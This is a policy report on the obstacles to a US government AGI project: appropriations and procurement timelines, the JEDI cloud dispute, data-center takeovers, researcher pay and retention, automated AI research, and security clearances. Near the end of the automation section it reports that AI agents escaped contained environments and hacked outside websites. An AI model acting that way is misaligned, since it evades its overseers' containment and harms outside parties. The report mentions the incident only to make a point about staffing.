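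Congress can also act very quickly. On 24 February 2020 the White House asked for emergency money to fight Covid-19, and eleven days later the president signed a law providing $8.3 billion. Lawmakers can also write exceptions into a stopgap funding bill, and the budget office's latest list of requests includes $5 billion for Golden Dome, a missile-defense system. A party that controls both chambers can pass some spending through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Pentagon requested $350 billion through reconciliation for fiscal 2027, on top of $1.1 trillion in ordinary appropriations, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The administration will probably lose that option in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

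An agency can also move money it already has, within limits that Congress sets. In recent years Congress has let the Pentagon shift roughly $6 billion to $8 billion a year between accounts. Moving money creates opposition from the programs that lose it. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the Energy Department's Darío Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission, the department's program for using AI in science.

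The wait for money could therefore last from two weeks to nineteen months or more, depending mainly on how much Congress shares the president's sense of urgency. An AGI project would start at a disadvantage because the case for it rests on forecasts rather than on something every voter can see, such as a pandemic.

### Writing requirements and choosing a supplier

Before they publish a tender, officials define what they want and study the market. The federal contract database doesn't show how long this takes, because its records begin at publication. Pentagon contracts and orders worth $50 million or more took a median of 255 days from publication to signature in fiscal 2022, up from 185 days in fiscal 2019, according to GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024). New stand-alone contracts worth at least $250 million took a median of 322 days over the four years studied.

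The government could award contracts without competition, but this may not save much time. The law allows it when a need is unusually urgent, when only one company can do the work, or when revealing the requirement would endanger national security. GAO found that stand-alone contracts of $50 million or more in fiscal 2022 took a median of 262 days to award with competition and 207 without. In the previous year, the contracts without competition took longer. Officials still have to negotiate a price, and with a single supplier they have no rival offer to compare it with. These medians include many routine purchases, so an award that senior officials treated as an emergency could be much faster.

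Placing an order under an existing contract saves more time. Orders worth $250 million or more took a median of 129 days, about 40% as long as new contracts of that size, because the parties had already settled the general terms. The Pentagon can already buy commercial computing this way, under a cloud contract it signed with four companies in 2022. That contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, which would cover only a small part of an AGI project's cost.

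GAO's figures predate a large rewrite of the contracting rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main contracting rulebook, down to what the law and efficient buying require. Agencies began using shorter versions of the rules that year, before the regulation had been formally changed, and in June 2026 GAO still described the overhaul as under way. In November 2025 the Pentagon separately announced plans to buy more commercial products and give the officials who run groups of related programs more freedom to change requirements and move money.

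The rewrites mostly remove steps that agencies had imposed on themselves. They leave in place the Competition in Contracting Act, the 1984 law that requires competition for most contracts and makes agencies pause work when a losing bidder protests promptly. The project would also still need an appropriation. The rewrites may help agencies draft tenders and assess bids faster, but GAO's measurements end too early to show by how much.

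### Protests by losing bidders

A company that loses a competition can protest to GAO, which audits programs and also decides these disputes. If the company files within a few days of the award or the agency's explanation of it, the agency normally has to stop work until GAO rules. GAO has 100 days to decide, and GAO (2025) reports that it met the deadline in every case in fiscal 2025. GAO upheld only 14% of the protests it decided on the merits. But agencies often back down before a ruling, and including those cases, protesters got some relief 52% of the time.

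An agency can override the pause if it finds the circumstances too urgent to wait. It can also ignore the ruling, since GAO only makes recommendations. In December 2024, GAO found that the Air Force had bought satellite terminals from a bidder whose product lacked a certificate required by the tender. GAO recommended that the Air Force reassess the bids or rewrite the tender. The Air Force refused, arguing that the cost and delay would harm national security. Work on the contract had continued because the losing company had filed its protest too late for an automatic pause. GAO disagreed with the refusal but asked Congress only to repay what that company had spent on its bid.

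This case supports the view that a determined agency can push past the rules. Congress has since made protesting riskier by adding a financial penalty for some failed protests in its 2026 defense authorization act. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), by three Covington & Burling lawyers in Washington Technology, argues that there is no wave of frivolous protests to justify the penalty. Other transaction agreements also escape most of GAO's review, although in 2018 GAO upheld a protest against a large cloud agreement because the Pentagon had misused its authority to make them.

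A company can also sue in the US Court of Federal Claims, either after losing at GAO or instead of going there. The court has no 100-day limit, and agencies must obey its orders. In the worst case, the delay could therefore be longer than the official durations.

### The JEDI cloud contract

The Pentagon planned to buy cloud computing for the whole department from one company through the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The effort began with a memo from the deputy defense secretary, who wanted the Pentagon to adopt cloud computing faster, and ended more than five years later with a different contract.

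| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and drafting the tender | 13 September 2017 to 26 July 2018 | 10 months |
| Bidding, early protests and the choice of Microsoft | 26 July 2018 to 25 October 2019 | 15 months |
| Amazon's lawsuit, until the Pentagon canceled the contract | 25 October 2019 to 6 July 2021 | 20 months |
| A new tender and award to four companies | 6 July 2021 to 7 December 2022 | 17 months |

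The software company Oracle protested in August 2018, before bids were due, arguing that the Pentagon should choose more than one supplier. GAO rejected the protest 100 days later, in November. Oracle then sued, claiming among other things that people with ties to Amazon had influenced the tender, and lost in July 2019. A new defense secretary reviewed the plan that summer, and the Pentagon chose Microsoft in October. Even so, the time from tender to award was only about 40% longer than GAO's median for contracts of that size.

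Amazon's lawsuit caused the longest delay. The company went straight to court in November 2019 and claimed that President Trump's hostility towards it had biased the decision to choose Microsoft. In February 2020 the judge ordered the Pentagon to stop work, on the narrower ground that officials had probably misjudged part of Microsoft's offer for data storage. The Pentagon had argued that a delay would harm national security, but the judge was not persuaded. Officials reassessed the bids and chose Microsoft again in September. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the claim of political interference. Ten weeks later the Pentagon canceled the contract, saying that its needs and the technology had changed.

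The Pentagon invited only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to bid on the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), and gave all four a place on the contract. The companies most likely to challenge the award therefore had little reason to sue. The award still came eight months later than planned because officials needed more time to assess four proposals.

The Pentagon's cloud purchase took 52 months from the first tender to the replacement award. OpenAI published its first GPT model six weeks before the tender and released ChatGPT a week before the replacement award. Military departments could buy cloud services through smaller contracts in the meantime, but those contracts would have been little help to a project that needed one very large block of computers.

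JEDI was an unusually bad case, and most large contracts never go to court. But companies fought over JEDI because a single winner stood to gain so much, and an AGI contract could be many times larger. The government could split the work among several companies, as it did with JWCC, but it would lose some of the benefit of pooling computers. If it chose one company, it should expect the others to sue.

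### Public and private computing

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, citing figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results. Most of that is for data centers and their equipment, though some pays for warehouses and offices. Matching the total would take about two-thirds of the $1.1 trillion in ordinary appropriations that the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027.

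The government spends far less than the four companies on its own AI research. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). At their planned rate, the companies would spend that much in less than three days, and not all of the $5 billion is for computers.

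The Genesis Mission has moved fast for a federal program. The Energy Department began taking applications in March 2026, offering $293 million, and received more than 8,000 responses. FedScoop's *Energy Department's CIO office is here to ‘feed’ the Genesis Mission team* reports that staff saved a week or two by sorting them with AI tools. The department announced the first 278 projects in July and had 297 by October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). About four months from call to selection compares well with the Pentagon's record on large contracts. But research awards are easier to make than hardware purchases, and a department can spread them among many recipients, so fewer powerful companies are disappointed.

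Genesis also depends on companies for much of its computing. Its partners have contributed $2.5 billion in computing and technology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, more than eight times the sum in the March call. Microsoft promised $40 million of cloud computing and AI credits over three years, Burt reports. These contributions let the department skip the purchasing sequence but leave it dependent on what companies choose to give.

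The Energy Department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 processors of the kind that can train AI models. The department announced the contract for about $600 million in August 2019, and the machine reached first place in the world rankings 63 months later, in November 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024.

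Bureaucracy explains only part of that difference. El Capitan's builders had to wait for a processor that did not exist when they signed the contract, and the machine simulates nuclear weapons with a numerical precision that AI training does not need. xAI bought chips that were already on sale and installed them in a disused factory. A government in a hurry could do the same, and the Energy Department has moved in that direction. In October 2025 it announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which companies will help fund in return for a share of its use.

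### Taking over data centers or building new ones

The government could avoid most of the delay by taking over existing data centers, which already have permits, power, cooling, chips and technicians. If the owner kept running the site under federal direction, the government would not need to put any hardware out to tender. It would mainly need to tell the owner whose models to train.

The legal and financial work could still take time. Federal law lets the government take land immediately by depositing the estimated price with a court and settling the final price later, but only if Congress has authorized the purchase. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 without authorization from Congress, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The government might avoid a seizure by finding a willing seller or issuing an order under the Defense Production Act, although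 a court could review that order too.

Taking over an AI company would not necessarily give the government the computers the company uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from larger firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the government might acquire only rental agreements, and the owners might want to use the computers for something else. Those firms' data centers also run websites, banks and hospital systems. The government could push these customers out, but any capacity it took from them would disrupt another part of the economy.

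The benefit of a takeover would also fade as the chips aged. Within two or three years the project would need newer ones, and probably far more of them. If an agency bought them, the project would have to go through the budget cycle again for each expansion, unless Congress had approved several years of funding in advance.

Without shortcuts, the government would need almost three years before it could start building a new data center: nineteen months to get the money, ten or eleven from tender to award, and three for a bid protest at the Government Accountability Office. Officials could save some time by publishing the tender before the appropriation, provided they signed nothing until the money arrived. Renting capacity in a company's new building would also save time, but budget rules can make an agency count most of the cost of a long lease on a purpose-built facility at the outset, so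 it would again have to find the money first.

Waiting for permits and power delays private builders too, so it adds less to the gap between a state project and a private one. Utilities can take years to connect a large site, and manufacturers of transformers and gas turbines have long waiting lists. A federal project would more often need an environmental review, though a 2023 law generally limits the most detailed reviews to two years. But the government owns large sites near power lines, and in 2025 the Energy Department selected four of them for AI data centers. With those sites and a priority order for transformers, a state project could get power sooner than a company would.

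## Hiring researchers under federal pay limits and keeping them

Researchers training a leading AI model have to decide what to train it on, how to do it, and what to change when a training run goes wrong. Few people have done this work at the largest scale. The government could recruit them one by one, in competition with the companies, or take over a company and try to keep its team. Federal pay limits matter most if the government recruits, while resignations are the greater risk if it takes over a company.

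### What the government can pay

The General Schedule is the pay scale for most federal professionals. Federal law caps pay on it, including the supplement for working in an expensive city, at the salary of an assistant secretary, which is $197,200 in 2026. A separate scale for senior scientists goes up to $228,000.

Congress has created several ways around these limits. An agency can ask the Office of Personnel Management to designate a post as critical and then pay up to $253,100, a cabinet secretary's salary. The president can approve more in writing, and the law sets no upper limit. At most 800 posts across the government can have this status at once. That would be enough for the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner had in mind, if other agencies didn't need many of the posts. DARPA can also pay a handful of technical experts up to one and a half times a cabinet salary, or about $380,000.

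Temporary assignments avoid federal pay limits by keeping a researcher on another employer's payroll. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow a researcher from a university or a nonprofit laboratory for up to four years and reimburse the salary. AI companies do not qualify, but the Pentagon has an exchange program in which a company lends an employee and keeps paying them. In June 2025 the Army tried another approach, commissioning four technology executives, including OpenAI's product chief and Meta's chief technology officer, as part-time reserve officers. These arrangements can supply advisers but would work poorly for a project's core staff, because people still on a company's payroll would be making decisions that affected that company and its rivals.

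Working for a contractor is the widest exception to federal pay limits. Under contracts that cover a contractor's costs, the government reimbursed up to $671,000 of each person's pay for 2025. The contractor can add its own money, and agencies can exempt scientists and engineers whose skills they need from the reimbursement limit. Most fixed-price contracts are not subject to the limit.

### What the companies pay

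The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, citing figures the company had shown to investors. The average covers all staff and excludes salaries, so a typical researcher may well have earned more. But a few very large awards could have raised the average, and shares in a private company can lose value before employees can sell them.

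| Way of employing a researcher | Ceiling on yearly pay | OpenAI's average stock award as a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | 7.6 |
| Senior scientist scale | $228,000 | 6.6 |
| Critical position, without the president's approval | $253,100 | 5.9 |
| DARPA's highest-paid experts | About $380,000 | 4.0 |
| Contractor, under a contract that reimburses costs | $671,000 reimbursed (2025); the employer can pay more | 2.2 |
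| Temporary assignment from a company | None; the company pays | Not applicable |

The gap is far larger for the best-known researchers. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke, then 24, about $250 million over four years. One year of that would pay about 317 civil servants at the General Schedule cap. jhallard, a former employee of a leading AI company, guesses in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th.

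Even so, researchers cost far less than computers. Paying 300 of them $1.5 million each would cost $450 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A government that could afford the data centers could also afford these salaries, if Congress allowed them.

Congress has allowed higher pay in other fields. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's research on infectious diseases, earned about $480,000 in 2022 under a special authority for health scientists. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sells electricity, sets its own pay and gave its chief executive about $10 million in fiscal 2023. President Trump had attacked the chief executive's pay in 2020, when it was lower, and removed the corporation's chairman that year. A law creating an AGI project could let it set its own pay too, but members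 of Congress would then have to defend paying hundreds of people several times the president's $400,000 salary.

Money might not be enough anyway. Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm, quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2026), point out that Meta was offering top researchers more than $100 million and spending $125 billion on chips that year, and was still failing to catch up. They were warning Europeans who want their own state-backed AI model, but an American agency starting from nothing would have the same trouble. Even if it matched Meta's offers, it could end up with highly paid researchers who had never worked together.

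Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* traces these salaries to an old belief in the software industry that one exceptional engineer is worth ten ordinary ones. It disputes that belief and argues that teams do the most consequential work. If that is right, a government laboratory could do without the highest-paid researchers, but it would still need a team that works well, which is harder to recruit than an individual. The argument therefore favors taking over an existing private company, or contracting with it, over building a new agency.

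Conflict-of-interest law also generally makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own investments. A researcher who left OpenAI for a federal project would probably have to sell any OpenAI shares or get a waiver, and would give up shares the company had promised for future years of work. The government can let new officials postpone the tax on such a sale, but it cannot guarantee that they will find a buyer.

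In a takeover, those shares would be one of the main reasons for researchers to stay. If the government seized the companies without compensation, as Ackerman proposes, it would also destroy much of the researchers' wealth. A government that wanted to keep the researchers would have to pay for their shares, ideally over several years of further work.

### Hiring time and recent losses

Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal 2023, and in May 2025 the Trump administration set a goal of fewer than 80. Either wait would be a small delay for an AGI project, because officials could recruit while they waited for money and computers, and Congress could let the project skip most of the competitive process. The 101-day average also describes ordinary vacancies, for which candidates apply. Officials who wanted a few hundred particular people would have to approach them,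 and persuading some of them would take months.

The government's recent record of keeping technical staff is more worrying. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, closed 18F, a team of around 90 people who built software for other agencies. Politico reported the following month that nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service were leaving. This small Pentagon team had recruited technologists from industry for short stints, much as an AGI project might. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also lost many senior people in 2025, including a new chief who arrived in the spring and left in December.

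That same December, the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a program to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years. Most would be early in their careers and earn roughly $150,000 to $200,000. More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed up as partners, and recruits can hope to work for one of them afterwards. The program is a sensible way to address a shortage of young software engineers, but it does little for a project that needs people who have already trained leading models, because they would have to give up the kind of job that recruits hope to get.

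The Pentagon's weapons programs have similar trouble. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) surveyed program offices by questionnaire. According to MeriTalk, 40 of the 48 programs assessed reported workforce problems. Staff cuts affected 37 programs, and 33 had difficulty hiring or keeping people. Some offices said that the remaining staff had heavier workloads and that departing colleagues had taken knowledge with them.

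The figure of 37 is weak evidence about whether people would want to work on an AGI project, because the government chose many of those cuts. It approved more than 48,000 Pentagon employees, 6.3% of the department's workforce, for a deferred resignation program in the first half of 2025. A president who gave an AGI project high priority would presumably exempt it from such a program. The 33 programs with hiring and retention trouble are more relevant, but they mostly need engineers and contract managers, and GAO did not measure how much the shortages delayed them.

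### Whether researchers would leave after a takeover

Few laws would stop researchers from leaving the project. California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher can resign from one company and join another the next day. Terms can be stricter elsewhere, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them. During the Second World War, the US War Manpower Commission required many workers in essential industries to get a release before changing jobs. A modern president would probably need a comparable emergency and a new law to impose a similar rule on AI researchers.

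No one appears to have published a survey of what staff at the leading companies would do if the government took over. In 2019, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies, and most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers the same year. A majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer strongly opposed military work on logistics. Most of today's staff joined their companies after these surveys, but the answers suggest that researchers would react more to what the government asked them to build than to government ownership.

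Open letters are a poor guide to how many people will resign. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract, which removed that reason for others to leave. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over her company's own Pentagon deal, but no mass departure followed.

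The most credible threat to quit came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. The board gave in within days, so we don't know how many would have left. This differs from the Google letters because the employees had one demand, had a new employer ready to take them, and stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

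In two cases, groups of employees left over the direction of their organization. A group of senior OpenAI employees resigned in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. In the other case, President Trump turned the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, into the home of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency in January 2025. The new managers dismissed about 40 people in February. Later that month, 21 of the roughly 65 who remained resigned together in protest.

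The Digital Service is the closest of these cases to a takeover, and it lost about a third of its remaining staff in a day. But those who left had just seen colleagues lose their jobs, and most could probably have earned more elsewhere even before the change. Researchers at a nationalized company might be treated better. The resignation of the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon in September 2026 is even weaker evidence. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), he called for a pause in development, so his complaint was about the pace of the work, not who controlled it.

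A takeover could slow a company well before many people resign. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a company to remove a model's built-in limits. People first stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so work on the modified model takes twice as long as it should. Three or four senior researchers then leave, probably from the alignment teams. Managers reorganize their teams, which distracts everyone else. Investors mark the company down, its stock awards lose value, and the staff who came for the money leave too. The scenario ends with the government owning a company that has fallen behind.

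This is a thought experiment by someone who has worked in such a company, and each step is plausible, but the argument depends heavily on researchers having somewhere better to go. If the government took over one company, rivals would start recruiting its researchers within hours. If it took over all the leading companies at once, researchers who wanted to stay in the field and in the United States would have few alternatives, so fewer would probably leave. Some who stayed might do less work, and a civil-service employer would have less to motivate them with than a company, which can offer shares and promotions.

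Researchers could also go abroad, and some already have. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 after about 17 years to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In May 2025 the European Union announced €500 million over three years to attract scientists of all kinds. That would cover one year of OpenAI's average stock award for fewer than 400 people. Europe cannot outbid American companies, but it could compete more easily if the US government cut those companies' salaries to civil-service levels.

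Government policy can also push foreign researchers out. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's hostile public stance towards China. A project that required clearances would exclude most foreign researchers. In June 2026, after the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its newest models, Yo Shavit of OpenAI warned colleagues on visas that they might soon be unable to do their jobs. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by thezvi, quotes Shavit alongside a commenter who recalled Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist whom the United States deported in 1955 and who went on to build China's missile program.

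### What the UK AI Security Institute managed to do

The British government has recruited from leading AI companies while paying far less than they do. It founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and then led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Within about two years the institute employed more than 100 technical staff.

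The institute's job advertisements have offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on seniority, plus a generous pension. The top figure is about $190,000, slightly below the American cap, and the institute reached it only by adding a special allowance to ordinary civil-service pay. People who could have earned several times as much still accepted. The United States has also recruited such people, on a smaller scale. In 2024 it hired Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's alignment research, for its own AI Safety Institute.

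The gap between federal and company pay overstates how hard it is to recruit at least some good researchers. People who worry about the dangers of AI may accept a large pay cut to work on them, especially if they have already made money at a company. A respected leader also helps, because researchers care who they work with.

Recruiting for an AGI project would differ from recruiting for the institute, which tests models that companies have built. The institute doesn't need people who can manage an enormous training run, and its staff are not helping to bring AGI closer. Someone who left OpenAI because it moved too fast might refuse to build the same system for the Pentagon. Other researchers would find a national mission attractive, particularly if they feared that China would build AGI first. The British experience suggests that a project could fill its safety teams more easily than the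 teams that make models more capable. It would then move more slowly but have a larger share of its staff working on safety, unless it took over a company to fill the other teams.

### Whether automated researchers could replace them

Researchers' power to leave matters only as long as the work needs them. After the order against Anthropic on 12 June (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), Tyler Cowen listed constraints on what the government could do next and doubted that it could run the laboratories itself (*Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, Marginal Revolution, 2026). The AI commentator Andrew Curran disagreed, replying that automated researchers would remove the need for the laboratories' staff.

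Cowen had made a broader version of his argument in March. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes his view that private companies built the strongest models, that governments have generally failed to scale up advanced software projects, and that nationalization would therefore give competitors the lead. In reply, Curran accepts that a government would manage human researchers badly but denies that this will continue to matter.

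jhallard sees the same possibility as a weakness in the case for researchers' bargaining power. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people may break under pressure. If it came to depend on 15 executives who oversee automated research, it would look more like an ordinary defense contractor, and the government knows how to put pressure on executives. A patient government could wait for that change and then take control without losing much. It might also wait in vain, since the last 50 people in the building could turn out to be the ones whose judgment no system can replace.

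By late 2026 the companies had automated much of the work but still relied on people to direct it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May, but writing code is only part of research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These estimates deserve some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them. Even if they are accurate, people still led about three-quarters of the work.

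OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

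An outside test found the same weakness in judgment. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the result fits the companies' accounts, in which AI systems are better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing.

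Curran's reply is therefore wrong about 2026, but it is more reasonable as a forecast, because Anthropic's estimate rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the government decided in early 2027 to build its own data centers by the ordinary route, they would be ready only after that date. A project that began by taking over a company in 2027 would still depend on the company's staff from the first day.

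Automation would also change how many researchers the government had to hire and keep. If 50 were enough, a president could fit them all into the existing allowance for critical positions and approve whatever salaries they wanted. But those 50 would know how much the project needed them, and losing five would hurt the project far more than losing five from a staff of several hundred.

Curran's reply would help the government only if the automated researchers existed before the people who build them left. If the staff left a year too early, the project would have the last model they finished and nobody experienced enough to train the next one. Companies also need people to supervise the automated work. The Associated Press reported that agents from leading laboratories had hacked into outside websites after escaping the closed environments meant to contain them, and that OpenAI had paused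 training of its most advanced models. Somebody has to notice such behavior, understand it and decide when to stop, and the staff best able to do this are among those jhallard expects to leave first.

Private companies outside the project would have automated researchers as well. Automation could therefore solve much of the government's staffing problem without making its project any faster relative to theirs.

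## Clearing staff and building secure workplaces

New staff on a classified project cannot see classified material until the government grants them a security clearance. Congress wrote most of the rules on pay and spending, but the clearance system rests mainly on presidential orders, so a president can change much of it without Congress. The main order is President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995).

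### How a researcher gets a clearance

A researcher needs a federal agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor their clearance, and Clinton's order generally allows sponsorship only if the job will foreseeably require classified information. Under federal regulations on eCFR, a contractor's employees also may not see classified information until the government has cleared the company itself.

To get that approval, the company must send in its ownership chart, a list of key managers and a declaration of foreign interests within 20 days after officials accept its sponsorship, according to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that does most federal vetting, then looks into any parent companies and private equity backers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken money from Gulf state investment funds, so officials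 would have foreign investment to examine. But AI companies that already serve classified networks have presumably been through most of this, or work through a partner that has.

A researcher applying for a clearance fills in Standard Form 86, which runs to more than 100 pages and asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. According to the Office of Personnel Management's notes on the form, answering is voluntary, but officials cannot complete an investigation without the answers. Investigators then check police, credit and employment records. For a top secret clearance, the higher of the two main levels, they also interview people who know the applicant.

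Other officials then use written guidelines to decide whether the results justify a clearance. A researcher with no criminal record can still have difficulty getting cleared. Close relatives in China count against an applicant, and so does recent marijuana use, even in California, where it is legal under state law.

A top-secret clearance doesn't give access to every top-secret file. Intelligence agencies put their most sensitive material into compartments, and a researcher needs separate approval for each one, which at some agencies requires a polygraph test. Clinton's order also requires a "need-to-know" decision before anyone sees classified information. An AGI project would probably create its own compartments, perhaps one for training methods and another for the finished model.

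Officials can shorten the wait by granting interim access after a few quick checks, while the full investigation continues. Interim access doesn't normally cover compartmented information, but a president can authorize that too. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim top-secret and compartmented access for new White House staff for up to six months. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* describes a report that one aide, who may have received this access, worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process. A similar order could let an AGI project's American staff start work within days. Until the investigations were finished, the government wouldn't know how large a risk it was taking.

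### Waiting times in 2026

Official waiting times for clearances vary widely, depending on whose cases officials count and whether they leave out the slowest. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting, covers the whole government. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, publishes DCSA's figures for contractors, most recently in September. Its earlier article, *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance?* (2026), gives contractor times on the older measure, which excluded the slowest tenth of cases.

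| Measure | Secret level | Top-secret level |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April to June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |
| Whole process, all federal staff and contractors, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process, contractors only, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole process, contractors only, all cases, reported in September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

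The contractor figures are the best guide for researchers who stay at an AI company, because the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. The official data are also somewhat suspect, because GAO found that more than 60% of the 2024 timing records it reviewed were inaccurate or incomplete.

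A contractor's employee waits 243 days for a top secret clearance, of which 20 are spent starting the case, 97 on the investigation and 126 on the decision. Faster investigations would therefore help with less than half of the wait. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quoted a DCSA official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" before passing the result to a person. The contractor figures came out three months later, so any time the agency saved had not yet made the whole process quick.

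The backlog is growing again, after falling during 2025 and reaching a low of 98,000 cases in January 2026. By the spring it had risen to 121,000 in the Performance Accountability Council's main report, or more than 152,000 in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), which doesn't explain the difference. Causes of the increase include more requests from the military and a surge of alerts about people who already hold clearances. About 250 prospective hires at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, were waiting for clearance in September, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

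The computer system meant to fix these delays is itself years late. After hackers stole personnel records on more than 22 million people in 2015, the Pentagon began building a replacement, the National Background Investigation Services, and expected to finish it in 2019. By the end of fiscal 2024, it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running, and it plans to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. In *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony to Congress for GAO, Czyz (2026) judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, which aims for completion by the end of fiscal 2027. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sees ‘fragile’ progress in troubled program for modernizing background check system* gives the target as the end of fiscal 2028.

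An AGI project might avoid most of this. A thousand researchers would add less than 1% to the backlog on either count, and officials could move them to the front of it. Anyone who already holds a Pentagon clearance can transfer it within the department in about two days. The ordinary waiting time is a fair forecast only if no senior official intervenes, and one probably would on a project that a president has made a priority. Clearing researchers who aren't citizens would be harder.

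### Researchers who are not citizens

Non-citizens do not qualify for a security clearance, but DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes an exception called a Limited Access Authorization. It allows access to information classified no higher than secret, covers one program or project, and ends when that work does. Before applying for one, a contractor needs either official permission to disclose the information to a foreigner or an export license. The non-citizen then undergoes the same investigation as someone seeking a top secret clearance.

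A copy of the Pentagon's security checklist on ATO Pathways adds that the authorization is for rare cases in which a project urgently needs someone's unusual skill and no American who could get a clearance is available. Interim access is not allowed. Clinton's order also limits people with the authorization to information the United States would be willing to release to their own country. A British researcher might therefore see a good deal, while a Chinese researcher might see almost nothing.

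Researchers can solve the problem by becoming citizens, but this takes years. Permanent residents usually have to wait five years before they can apply, and many researchers are still on temporary visas. The government can speed up naturalization for people who make an extraordinary contribution to national security, but only for five people a year.

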